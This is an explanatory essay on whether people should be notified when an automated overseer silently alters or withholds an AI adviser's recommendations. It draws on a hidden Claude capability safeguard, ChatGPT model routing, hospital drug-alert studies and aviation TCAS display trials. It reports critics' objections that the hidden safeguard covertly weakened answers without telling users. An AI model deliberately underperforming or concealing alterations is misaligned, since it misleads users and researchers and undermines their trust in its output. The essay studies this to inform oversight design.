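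Anthropic gave its reasons for secrecy in statements after the release. A hidden safeguard is harder to probe, so the company could aim it at a narrower range of requests. In the fullest statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one had allowed it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

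Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, explained that a user could ask for help and unknowingly get a deliberately weakened answer. This would be especially damaging for a researcher. If an experiment based on the model's advice went badly, the researcher could not tell whether the idea was wrong or the safeguard had weakened the answer, and might abandon a good idea.

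WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reported two further objections from Will Brown, research lead at the AI startup Prime Intellect: developers would not have known whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules, and outside firms that test models for safety could have been measuring a weakened version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called Anthropic's reasons for the restriction fully legitimate but described the hidden approach as a serious mistake.

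Anthropic reversed the decision within about two days, apologizing and saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would see this every time. Developers using Anthropic's API would get a refusal with a reason, which the revised system card describes as a structured category. They could also choose to have another model answer automatically.

According to WIRED, Anthropic said that making the safeguard visible meant it had to cover a wider range of requests, and that more harmless ones would trigger it. The company's statements gave no figure for the increase. The biology safeguard, which was visible from the start, shows how often a visible safeguard can catch harmless requests. It initially sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic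 rewrote the rules behind it in August 2026 and cut the number of biology questions diverted by about 85%. In the weeks before, users had complained and joked about the harmless questions it caught, which they could do because they could see when it diverted them.

This overseer restricted its users and did not correct mistakes for them, which limits what the case can show about control rooms and clinics. The alarm test gives the opposite result here, because a user who learns that an answer is weaker than it could have been can ask a different model, do the work by hand or complain to Anthropic. The main reason for secrecy also does not apply to a corrective overseer, since operators have no motive to get past it. Telling them about alterations would not force anyone to make the overseer less precise.

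The critics' main objection does apply to false alterations, where a corrective overseer spoils sound advice without telling the operator. The operator is then in the same position as the AI researcher. The advice is worse than it should be, nothing on the screen shows this, and the operator may blame the adviser or a good plan.

An employer's corrective overseer checks finished advice, so it always has the original and can save it. Anthropic's hidden safeguard lacked this advantage because it influenced the answer while the model was producing it. There was no better original to recover unless someone ran the request again without the safeguard.

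### What a usable record contains

The original advice is the most important item in the record, as the 166 unrecoverable gene files show. Someone reviewing an alteration later would need:

- the adviser's original text and the text that the operator saw
- the time, and the question or situation that led to the advice
- the data that the overseer used to check it
- the rule that triggered the alteration, and the overseer's explanation if it produced one
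- the versions and settings of both systems
- what the operator did next and, where anyone knows, how it turned out

Version numbers matter because an update to either system can change how many alterations are right. In the invented example, overseer A goes from useful to harmful when the adviser improves and the overseer does not. A reviewer who cannot tell which version produced which advice might average the two periods and miss the change. It also helps to record the reasons for alterations using a fixed set of categories, which are far easier to count than free-text explanations.

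The record should include advice the overseer left unchanged, because reviewers can find the errors it missed only there. It should also show when the overseer was switched off or not working, because a period without corrections could otherwise look like a run of good advice.

Keeping all this creates privacy problems. A hospital's record would contain patients' details, and any employer could use its record to monitor staff. Anthropic stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives, and logs every time a person looks at the data. Some customers still objected, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model because of the storage rule. A hospital or grid company that runs its own overseer can keep the record in-house, but it still has to decide who may open it and when to delete it. Thirty days may be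 too short if the effects of a wrong drug dose take months to appear.

### Who reads it, and how often

The engineers who maintain the overseer need the record to find faults, but they may not know whether a particular change was right. A pharmacist has to judge a changed drug dose, and an experienced grid engineer has to judge a change to advice about the grid. Investigators need the record after an accident. Operators should be able to open it too, at least after a shift, because they may remember circumstances that both systems had no data on.

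In the invented example, overseer B makes 47 alterations a week at a site that produces 1,000 recommendations. At two minutes each, an expert could read all of them in about an hour and a half. A site with 100 times as many recommendations would have to take samples. In a random sample of 100 alterations from each overseer, the expert would find about 4 wrong ones from B and about 30 from A, which is easily enough to tell the two apart.

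Missed errors are much harder to find this way. Overseer B leaves 953 recommendations unchanged, and only 5 of them are bad. A random sample of 100 would probably contain none of the bad ones. Reviewers would do better to look at unchanged advice that the operator rejected, or that came shortly before something went wrong.

Reading the record weekly would suit a stable system. After an update to the adviser or the overseer, reading it daily for the first week or two would be safer. Between reviews, software can count the alterations and alert the maintenance engineer if the number jumps, without adding to the operator's alarm list.

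One objection is that nobody reads logs, and the gene-name case supports it. The corrupted files were attached to published papers, where authors, reviewers, editors and readers could open them. Ziemann and colleagues found errors in the first few lines of some files, which suggested to them that nobody had properly reviewed the files before publication. Five more years of publicity about the errors made no measurable difference.

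Yet the same researchers showed that software can do the first check. Their scripts scanned 35,175 Excel files, and when the researchers opened every flagged file, they found only ten false positives. A person can do a simpler check by sorting the column of gene names, which brings the dates to the top. An overseer's record is easier to search than those files because it marks every alteration and stores the original beside it.

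Somebody still has to be responsible for reviewing the record. An employer could name a reviewer, set aside paid time for the work and have the reviewer report the share of alterations that were wrong. If nobody completed the review on time, or the share of wrong alterations rose above a set limit, the overseer could start notifying operators of every alteration until someone had dealt with the problem. Managers who wanted to spare their operators the interruptions would then have a reason to make sure the record was reviewed.

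Even a carefully reviewed record comes too late for the person affected by a mistake. A review on Friday can stop an overseer from wrongly changing more prescriptions, but it cannot help a patient who received the wrong dose on Tuesday. Silent correction therefore suits work in which someone can reverse a bad recommendation or a later check will catch it. It is much harder to defend where one wrong change could kill someone before anyone reads the record.

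## The cases for telling selectively and for flagging instead of altering

One compromise is for an employer to notify operators only when knowing about a change could affect what they do next, and to keep the other changes only in the record. Another proposal is to stop the overseer from rewriting advice altogether. It would instead point out what looks wrong and let the operator decide what to do.

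### When a notice is worth sending

Five questions cover most of what makes an alteration worth an operator's attention:

- Did it change the recommended action, or only the wording?
- How much harm could follow if the overseer is wrong?
- How likely is the overseer to be right?
- Could someone undo the action later?
- Does the operator have time to read the notice and act on it?

The first question rules out unnecessary notices, because an operator who would do the same thing either way gains nothing from one. In the remaining cases, severe or irreversible harm is a reason to give notice, and so is the overseer's low confidence. The confidence figure is useful only if it matches results. About nine in ten of the alterations the overseer rates at 90% should turn out to be right, and reviewers can check this in the record.

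The table applies the questions to three invented alterations.

| | Name corrected | Drug dose changed | Switching advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer did | Changed "Kevin" to "Jane" in a medical summary | Cut a dose of blood thinner from 50 to 5 milligrams | Removed advice on how to relieve an overloaded power line |
| Did the recommended action change? | No | Yes | Yes, none is left |
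| Harm if the overseer is wrong | Usually small | A blood clot | A power cut |
| Overseer's confidence | 99% | 85% | 70% |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes | Not once a clot has formed | Only before the line disconnects |
| Time available | Hours | Ten minutes | Three minutes |
| Result | Record only | Notice with both doses and the reason | Alarm |

The dose change needs a notice because the doctor may have information about the patient that neither system has, and ten minutes is enough time to review the change. The withheld switching advice meets the process industries' definition of an alarm.

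### Alarm rationalization

Operators can't work through five questions during a shift, so someone has to answer them beforehand for each kind of alteration. Process plants already do this for alarms, in a review called alarm rationalization. Its goal, according to Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, is to find the minimum set of alarms that keeps the process safe and running normally.

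ISA divides the review into justification, documentation, prioritization and classification. Staff first compare each existing or proposed alarm with the criteria in the plant's "alarm philosophy", the document that defines what counts as an alarm there. The opening questions, according to Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, are whether the condition is abnormal and whether the operators need to respond. If an alarm passes, the staff write down its cause, its consequence, the operator's action and the value at which it goes off. They also compare the time left before the consequence with the longest time an operator takes to respond. The most common prioritization method then uses a grid that combines the severity of the consequence with the time available, according to a 2022 technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health.

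An employer could put each kind of alteration through the same review. The switching advice was withheld because the recommended step broke a safety rule. An operator who doesn't know this may keep waiting for advice until the line disconnects. An operator who does know can follow the standing procedure for overloads. If that takes two minutes and they have three, the alteration deserves a high-priority alarm. If it takes five, an alarm can't prevent the power cut, and the designers need another safeguard.

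The method works less well for an automated overseer than for a pressure gauge. A high-pressure alarm always means the same thing, but an overseer that uses a language model can make kinds of changes that no reviewer thought to list. The safest rule is to notify the operator of any unlisted kind of change until someone has reviewed that kind.

The review is also only part of the work. ISA's *alarm management questions that everyone asks* attributes most of the benefit to combining the removal of things that are not really alarms with training operators to respond to the rest and monitoring how the system performs.

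### Ranked drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have compared ranked and unranked warnings on a large scale. Their prescribing software checks each order against the patient's other drugs and warns the doctor about harmful interactions. The comparison with an overseer is loose, since these alerts concern the doctor's own order, not a change to an AI system's advice.

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, reviewed 71,350 alerts from two academic medical centers that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One center displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked orders for the most dangerous combinations. The other did not distinguish alerts by severity. Doctors complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the first center, compared with 34% at the second.

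The 100% doesn't show better attention, because the doctors there had no way to place the order. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence because doctors could override them. They accepted 29% of these alerts at the center with ranking and 10% at the other, though other differences between the two hospitals may explain part of that gap.

In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own carefully ranked alert system with commercial software. Every drug-interaction alert now interrupted the doctor, none blocked an order, and one click could dismiss a whole batch. Interrupting alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, and of the medium ones from 29.3% to 7.5%. The hospital later hid the least severe alerts, which halved the total, but acceptance of the most severe rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Sending fewer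 alerts therefore helped a little, but treating severe ones differently, as the old system did, had probably helped much more.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units in 2018 and 2019. The units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. Across 9,887 patients, staff gave those combinations 12% less often after statistical adjustment. The trial measured what patients received, which matters more than whether doctors clicked "accept". But four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the switch, so some of the improvement may have come from having alerts at all.

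Ranking alerts by severity doesn't guarantee that people will respond to the most serious ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions.

Many correct alerts also require no action from the doctor. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases the doctor was already dealing with the problem, or it didn't matter for that patient. An overseer's notice can likewise be redundant if the operator had already spotted the error and was going to ignore the advice.

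Prescribers accept narrowly targeted alerts more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), including 70% of the alerts for patients at higher risk. Acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency departments, so one threshold may not suit every group of operators.

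Some hospitals send ranked alerts to a pharmacist, who decides whether to contact the doctor. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, 44.8% of the critical alerts were relevant, compared with 28.6% of all alerts. The pharmacists dealt with the irrelevant ones so the doctors didn't have to. An overseer's notices could similarly go to a colleague of the operator when the decision can wait for a second person.

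### Disclosure on request and periodic summaries

Another option is to let operators find out about an alteration by asking. OpenAI's 2025 routing of sensitive ChatGPT conversations worked partly this way. According to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, the system switched models temporarily for individual messages, and ChatGPT would "tell you which model is active when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

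Sources differ on whether users received any other sign. The Decoder reported that a switch became obvious only if users asked about it, and heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* said the model could change without the user noticing. But in a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user complained of repeatedly getting answers labeled "GPT‑5 used" after choosing a different model, so at least some switches may have been marked. TechRadar noted that users could not turn the routing off.

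Disclosure on request doesn't take operators' attention until they ask for it, but it helps only those who already suspect something. In the invented example, Overseer B alters 47 of 1,000 recommendations, so an operator who asked about every one would hear "no" about 20 times for every "yes". The answer should come from the overseer's record, not from the adviser. A small button beside each recommendation could open the original text.

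A periodic summary reaches operators who never think to ask. A weekly summary could give the number of alterations and the cases in which reviewers found the overseer wrong. An operator who learned that most of overseer A's 19 false alterations involved newly approved drugs would know to look more closely at advice about such drugs the following week.

### The judgment behind the threshold

Critics of selective notice object that whoever sets the threshold makes a judgment that operators never see. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had first described its routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", but Turley's statement covered any sensitive or emotional topic. The users whose conversations were rerouted had no say in where the threshold was set.

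*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus in the literature on how many levels of severity drug interactions should have or what to call them. The companies that supply the ratings generally lack details about individual patients, so they rate each interaction for a generic case. One panelist argued that an interaction should count as more severe when doctors have an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk. A doctor who sees the word "moderate" can't tell how the company settled these questions.

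The name correction in the table shows how a reasonable threshold for reporting changes can hide something important. Changing "Kevin" to "Jane" is a small edit, but the wrong name might mean that the adviser had read another patient's file. If the reviewer classed name corrections as harmless and didn't report them, the doctor would lose the best clue to that mistake.

Confidence is a risky criterion too, because the overseer would not report alterations it was confidently wrong about. Operators may also take the absence of a notice as approval. An employer can reduce these problems by publishing the rules and having reviewers check a random sample of unreported alterations.

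An overseer with a good confidence score should also use it to avoid making changes that are more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose overseer A notifies operators of the 20 alterations it is least sure of, and 12 of them are wrong. The operators would have good reason to be suspicious of these alterations, but if the overseer had left the adviser's text alone in all 20 cases, only 8 would have been wrong, even before an operator reviewed them.

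### Flagging advice without changing it

Some designers would apply that rule to all advice. The overseer could show its own version beside the adviser's, mark the doubtful passage, or withhold the advice and say so. Showing both versions or marking a passage keeps the original in view, so an overseer's mistake does no harm unless the operator acts on it.

Flagging's weakness is that it depends much more than altering does on how operators respond, since its good corrections also do nothing unless the operator acts on them. If operators ignored the flags and followed the main text, 50 errors in 1,000 would get through with either overseer. If the overseers altered the text instead, 24 would get through with overseer A and 7 with overseer B.

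*EviACT* (2026) compares enforced and advisory checks on an AI agent that repairs faulty programs. In one version, a failed automated check stopped the agent from moving to the next step, and in the other the agent received the same results as advice. It solved 81.0% of 300 problems with enforced checks and 72.7% with advisory ones. This is evidence against only flagging problems, but the recipient was a program rather than a person, and the enforced checks blocked its progress without rewriting anything.

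### Experiments with second opinions

Evidence about people comes from experiments that show them an AI system's recommendation and a second opinion together. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked online workers to judge whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave an answer for each review and was right on 15. The researchers took the second opinions from other workers, chosen because they agreed with the AI often, about half the time or seldom.

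In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions made participants less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. With the peers who agreed most often, over-reliance fell by about 12% and under-reliance rose by about 6%. The AI was right in three times as many reviews as it was wrong, so the smaller rise in under-reliance affected more reviews, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

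In a second experiment, with 516 people, telling participants that the second opinion came from another AI model instead of a person made no significant difference to how much they relied on the main model. Accuracy was significantly lower in two of the four groups that saw second opinions than in the group that saw none.

The second opinions were poor, which makes these results weaker evidence against showing both versions. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that even the peers who agreed with the AI most often were right in only about 43% of the cases where they contradicted it. For those who agreed least, the figure was about 26%. In the invented example, overseer A is right in 70% of such cases and overseer B in 96%, so an operator would have much better reason to listen to either of them.

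Half the participants also finished the first experiment in under three minutes, which left about nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. Many can't have read the reviews properly. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used disagreement as a shortcut for judging the AI's overall accuracy, without working out who was right each time. A trained operator might take more care, but perhaps not when busy.

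The third experiment, with 336 people, offered second opinions only on request. Just over a third of those with the option used it, and they asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong. The researchers matched 31 people who had requested opinions from high-agreement peers with similar people who had no such option. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for the others, with no significant rise in under-reliance. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The result supports offering a button that shows the overseer's view, but the people who chose to ask may have differed from the comparison group in ways the matching didn't account for.

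In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 participants make 50 yes-or-no predictions about people's income, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. Each participant answered first, saw advice from AI models that were each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. On two of the three tasks, participants who saw advice from three models did better than those who saw advice from one (73.7% against 70.6% for income). Five models gave no further improvement.

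Disagreement among the models both helped and hurt participants. On the income task, those who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three models agreed on a wrong one, and 60% of the time when one model dissented. But a dissent also made participants less willing to adopt the majority's answer when it was right. With five models split three to two, seeing the advice did not improve accuracy on any task. When an adviser and an overseer disagree, operators have no majority to follow. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test an even split, but their result suggests that operators will need a reason for the disagreement as well as the two answers.

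The operator has to be able to evaluate the overseer's reason. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) gave business users an AI system's data analysis and asked them to find its flaws. In one task, the system was supposed to find the best price in a range but had tested only one price. The groups were tiny, but eight of nine people noticed this when they saw the system's steps laid out clearly, and only four of nine did when they also saw alternative methods. Some participants found the alternatives too technical, and a nurse might have the same trouble with an overseer's statistical reasons for preferring another dose.

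### Marked passages and withheld advice

Marking the doubtful passage gives the operator less to read than showing two full versions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) indirectly supports this approach. People relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies, and the paper suggests that software could detect and highlight those inconsistencies. An overseer could do that without knowing the right answer.

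*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for finding uncertain passages in AI-generated text, warns that highlighting them may lead readers to assume someone has checked the rest. Methods that look for inconsistency between repeated answers are weakest when a model gives the same false answer every time, so they would leave its most consistent mistakes unmarked.

The wording of a mark also matters. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that people responded better to instructions such as "verify results" than to general statements that AI makes mistakes. A mark reading "check the dose against the patient's weight" would therefore probably work better than one reading "low confidence".

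If the overseer withholds the advice, the operator has no wrong answer to follow. Research on selective prediction, in which a model declines cases it is unsure about, starts from the same idea. But withholding can change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions. One group always received advice. The other group learned beforehand that the AI would advise selectively, and saw only "No advice available." on two of the first six decisions.

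Both groups then received sound advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, 53% accepted it if the AI had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38% if it had always given some. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower when the AI had been selective (68% against 73%), but that difference could be chance. The researchers attribute the self-rated experts' higher acceptance to having fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgment. Engineers and doctors might react the same way, although the participants were online volunteers and the AI withheld advice at random.

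### Delay, first impressions and emergencies

Comparing two versions takes time. In the first movie-review experiment, people took significantly longer when the second opinion came from peers who often disagreed with the AI. The effect was small, but those participants were hurrying through a low-stakes task. An operator who has to look up a patient's test results or run another grid calculation will need much longer.

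People also tend to stay with the version they saw first. The old Boston prescribing system warned doctors as soon as they selected a drug, while the new one waited until they signed the order, when they had already done most of the work. The later timing may be one reason doctors accepted fewer warnings from the new system. An overseer that flags advice should therefore flag it before the operator starts acting on it, and preferably show both versions together.

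Even a well-informed operator can make things worse by overruling good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system's advice was right 75% of the time, and when people overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Flagging leaves the decision to the operator, so it works best where the overseer's objections are usually right or the operator has a way to check them.

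Flagging may offer no protection when operators have too little time to review the advice. If bad advice could cause harm within ten seconds and an operator needs thirty to compare two versions, the overseer has to block or replace the advice. Blocking can also be unsafe, because it leaves the operator without a recommendation while the emergency continues. The designers would have to choose a fallback action in advance, such as reducing the load on a power line, and train operators to expect it.

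## Whether operators catch more errors when they are told

None of the research discussed here counted how often operators catch false alterations, so any estimate of the benefit of telling them depends partly on assumptions. The closest field precedent for notifying an operator that an automated system has stepped in comes from aviation. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system whose instructions can override an air traffic controller's, and controllers usually find out only if the pilot tells them. Since a fatal collision in 2002, people in European aviation have debated whether to show these instructions on controllers' screens automatically, and working controllers have tested this in simulators. Laboratory studies have also examined how people respond when they learn that an AI system has withheld an answer or is unsure of one.

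### When the cockpit overrules the controller

The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. If it detects a risk of collision, it gives the pilots a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so their advisories don't conflict. Pilots must follow an advisory even if it contradicts a controller's instruction. SKYbrary's *ACAS*, guidance for controllers from an online aviation safety library, explains that TCAS takes precedence mainly because its information is more accurate and more current.

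On July 1, 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both airplanes had TCAS. One crew followed its TCAS advisory, but the other followed the controller's contradictory instruction. German investigators recommended developing a way to send advisories to controllers automatically. IFALPA, the airline pilots' federation, asked for the same thing in *ACAS Improvements* (2003).

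Radio reports are a poor substitute for an automatic display. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025) cites studies from 2009 in which controllers heard about half of all advisories within 16 seconds, and pilots reported only 48% of advisories to climb or descend. Some reports were also wrong or incomplete. *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017), by Belgium's air traffic control provider, Belgocontrol, gives an average delay of 29 seconds for radio reports to controllers handling cruising aircraft. An automatic display would show 95% of advisories within 8.9 seconds.

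TCAS resembles an overseer because it replaces a controller's instruction with its own. But the controller gave the original instruction, whereas an operator receives advice from an AI system. A controller who learns of an advisory should also normally stop giving that aircraft instructions, while an operator who learns of an alteration may need to question it. The trials can therefore show whether a notice keeps people from working against an overseer and helps them understand what is happening, but not whether people recognize when the overseer is wrong.

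### Thirty controllers watching replays

The first trial, RADE-1, took place in November 2003 at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (Dehn, 2009) describes how 30 controllers from ten European centers watched recordings of traffic in which TCAS issued advisories. They could not give instructions, and their role was like an instructor's when watching a trainee. Some recordings did not automatically display the advisory. Others displayed it in one of three ways, from a bare label to the advisory's full content.

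After each recording, the controllers took a memory test. With the display, they were better at recalling which advisory the pilots had received and whether the pilots had followed it. How much they improved depended mainly on how often the pilots' radio reports had been missing, incomplete or wrong. But the controllers were no better at recalling which aircraft were involved, where those aircraft were heading or whether the evasive maneuver had created a new conflict, and they rated their own awareness of the situation no higher.

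So people who saw the display learned the facts it contained, but there was no sign that they understood the wider situation any better. If the same holds for altered advice, a doctor who sees that an overseer cut a dose from 50 to 5 milligrams will know about the change but may be no better at judging whether 5 is right.

The controllers also discussed what would happen if the display failed. Most were not worried about a missing advisory, since they would be no worse off than without the display as long as pilots kept reporting by radio. A few suspected that pilots would report less once they knew about the display. A false advisory worried them more, because the controller and the pilot might each assume that the other was responsible for avoiding other aircraft. Most thought they could spot a false advisory by asking the pilot or checking the aircraft's altitude, but this could take time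 and distract them from other traffic.

A more immediate problem was that the display used the same yellow text on a red background as a separate warning that two aircraft were getting too close. Almost all the controllers found the two hard to tell apart, although the warning called for immediate action and the display usually meant that they should leave the aircraft alone. A notice that an overseer has already corrected something could cause the same confusion if it looked like an alarm.

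One worry was that the display would cause tunnel vision, holding controllers' attention at the expense of other traffic. One group complained that the most detailed version did this. EUROCONTROL tracked the controllers' eyes to check, but most of the recordings were too poor to use. Only one usable recording came from the most detailed version, so RADE-1 could not establish whether the display caused tunnel vision.

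### Twelve controllers directing traffic

In a second trial, in late 2005, controllers directed the traffic themselves. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) covers 12 controllers from four centers, who worked in pairs in a simulator. Each pair completed eight runs, four with the display and four without, for a total of 48. Each run included one advisory, which people playing the pilots reported either at once or only after the danger had passed.

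Producing realistic advisories was difficult. The staff had to repeat 12 runs because equipment failed, the people playing pilots made mistakes, the situation was unrealistic or no advisory occurred. In 25 of the 48 successful runs, an aircraft triggered the advisory by climbing or descending quickly toward a level next to another aircraft's. Errors by pilots, controllers or both caused the advisories in the other 23.

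| | With display (24 runs) | Without display (24 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that contradicted an advisory | 0 | 2 |
| Runs in which aircraft then came too close | 8 | 8 |
| Runs in which controllers told pilots about nearby traffic | 5 | 12 |
| Late or wrong answers to unrelated requests | 5 of 38 | 8 of 42 |

Both contradictory instructions came in runs without the display, the result supporters cite most. In the clearer case, the crew of a level aircraft received a TCAS advisory to climb, and the climb put them on course for a third aircraft above. About ten seconds later, the controller saw the aircraft climbing and told the crew to stay at their assigned altitude. The controller didn't know about the advisory, which the crew did not report until 23 seconds after it appeared, so an automatic display would probably have helped.

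The other case is weaker evidence. An aircraft climbed past its assigned altitude, and TCAS told the crew of a second aircraft to climb out of the way, toward a third. That crew reported the advisory after 17 seconds. The controller then told them to descend, although controllers aren't supposed to redirect an aircraft that is responding to an advisory. A display might have alerted the controller sooner, but the controller already knew about the advisory when giving the instruction. By then TCAS had taken the third aircraft into account, and it later advised the crew to descend as well.

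Two events are too few to show that the display prevented anything. If it made no difference, each event was equally likely to occur with or without it, so both would occur without it about one time in four. With five events, the chance of all five occurring without it would be about one in 32, but at the trial's rate, observing five would take about 120 runs. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that the result could be due to chance. It also pointed out that the controllers had just been reminded not to instruct aircraft responding to an advisory, so such mistakes may be more common in real work.

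The memory test gave better evidence. Controllers remembered the encounter significantly better with the display when a pilot's or controller's error had caused the advisory. The display made no significant difference when the cause was a fast climb or descent, or across all runs combined. EUROCONTROL suggests that the display helps mainly when controllers have already partly lost track of the situation, which would also explain why people watching replays gained less. An operator might likewise learn most from notices about an adviser's surprising mistakes and little from notices about an overseer's routine corrections.

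Controllers remembered more with the display, but they did not clearly control the traffic better. Aircraft came closer than the rules allow in eight runs with the display and eight without. In every case, at least one of the aircraft had been part of the original encounter. EUROCONTROL had hoped the display would help controllers plan for what happened after an advisory, but this result is no evidence that it did. The display also did not help more when the pilots reported late, which was when controllers had the most to gain from it.

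Controllers were also less likely to tell pilots about nearby traffic when they had the display, and the difference was statistically significant. EUROCONTROL had planned to treat such messages, with some reservations, as a sign that controllers understood the situation, so by that measure the display made performance worse. After talking with pilots and controllers, it concluded that the messages could distract a busy crew and that controllers who had information in common with pilots might have less need to talk. This explanation is plausible, but EUROCONTROL arrived at it only after the experiment had begun, and the trial did not test it.

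The results showed no sign of tunnel vision. After each encounter, the people playing pilots made an unrelated request, such as for a more direct route. Controllers answered late or wrongly slightly less often with the display than without it. But they answered most requests correctly and on time in both conditions, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a small loss of attention. A second measure, how often controllers were late in handing aircraft over to the next sector, was inconclusive.

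Most of the 12 controllers liked the display, though one rejected it outright. Seven said it had confused them at least once. One pair said controllers would need training, because a warning usually means "do something" and this one meant the opposite.

### Why some countries show advisories and others don't

Later research did not settle whether the display improves safety. *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller*, a 2014 release from SESAR JU, the European partnership for modernizing air traffic control, describes simulations at Langen, Germany. The simulations confirmed that the display was feasible, but they could not reproduce authentic advisories and produced no figures on safety. According to SKYbrary, however, the research was inconclusive because nobody ran real-time simulations.

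The UK's aviation regulator forbids displaying the advisories to controllers. Its main reason, according to Belgocontrol, is that not every advisory requires a pilot to depart from the controller's instruction. If the screen showed all advisories alike, a controller might stop directing an aircraft that still needed directions. The regulator also found no assurance that the data would be reliable and no agreed procedures for using them.

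The international federation of air traffic controllers opposes the display too. It argues that the automatic message, unlike a pilot's radio report, does not confirm that there is an advisory, that the crew is following it or that the aircraft is leaving its assigned path. The message can also be out of date. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the current version of TCAS can change a climb into a descent after as little as five seconds, which is less time than the display might take to show the original advisory.

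These objections stem from a question about responsibility. Under international rules, a controller stops being responsible for keeping an aircraft away from others once the pilot reports an advisory or leaves the assigned path to follow one. If the pilot gets an advisory but ignores it, the controller is still responsible. A controller who sees only the automatic message can't tell which has happened.

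In RADE-2A, the controllers disagreed about whether responsibility should pass to the pilot when the resolution advisory (RA) appears on the controller's screen or only when the pilot reports it. Lawyers from EUROCONTROL and Germany's air traffic control provider suggested that the controller's responsibility for an aircraft should end "once informed of an RA", whether by radio or on screen. Belgocontrol rejected the idea, arguing that pilots would not know when a controller had stopped looking after them, since only some control centers have the display.

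Belgocontrol found that practice varied across Europe in 2017. Hungary showed controllers the advisories but required them to ignore these when deciding what instructions to give. In practice, controllers usually waited for the pilot to confirm. The Czech Republic also used the display for information only, and trained controllers not to contradict an advisory. France and the United States had decided against using the display. By 2012, Tokyo, Belfast and Cardiff had installed it and then disabled it, partly because it added another alert to crowded screens. Belgocontrol recommended keeping its own display for information and turning off the sound. The ATM Master Plan, Europe's schedule for modernizing air traffic control, set the end of 2023 as the target for full operation.

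An overseer's notice could also leave it unclear who is responsible for fixing a problem. A grid operator who reads "Recommendation withheld" can't tell from it whether the overseer has started a fallback action or left the overload for the operator to fix. The notice has to specify who is handling the problem whenever two people or systems could each assume that the other is.

### Telling people that an AI system has withheld its answer

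Experiments on selective prediction are closer to the operator's situation, because the people in them normally receive advice from an AI system. When the system leaves a decision to the person, designers can tell the person this, show them the system's uncertain answer, do both, or do neither.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi and colleagues used real data from wildlife conservation to compare what people could be told when an AI system leaves a decision to them. People were significantly more accurate when they knew the system had left the decision to them but did not see its answer. Because what people were told affected their accuracy, the researchers warned against judging such a system without testing it on real users.

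This supports telling people that an overseer has acted, but makes it less clear whether they should also see the adviser's original text. An answer that a system withholds is more likely than usual to be wrong, and people who see it may anchor on it. The same is true of the original version of advice that an overseer has altered, although that version is also the best clue that the alteration was a mistake.

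A designer could handle this by showing the notice first and the original advice only when the operator asks for it, preferably after the operator has formed a view. Bondi and colleagues did not test that arrangement. The system in their experiment withheld answers without replacing them, so the result applies more directly to overseers that remove advice than to those that correct it.

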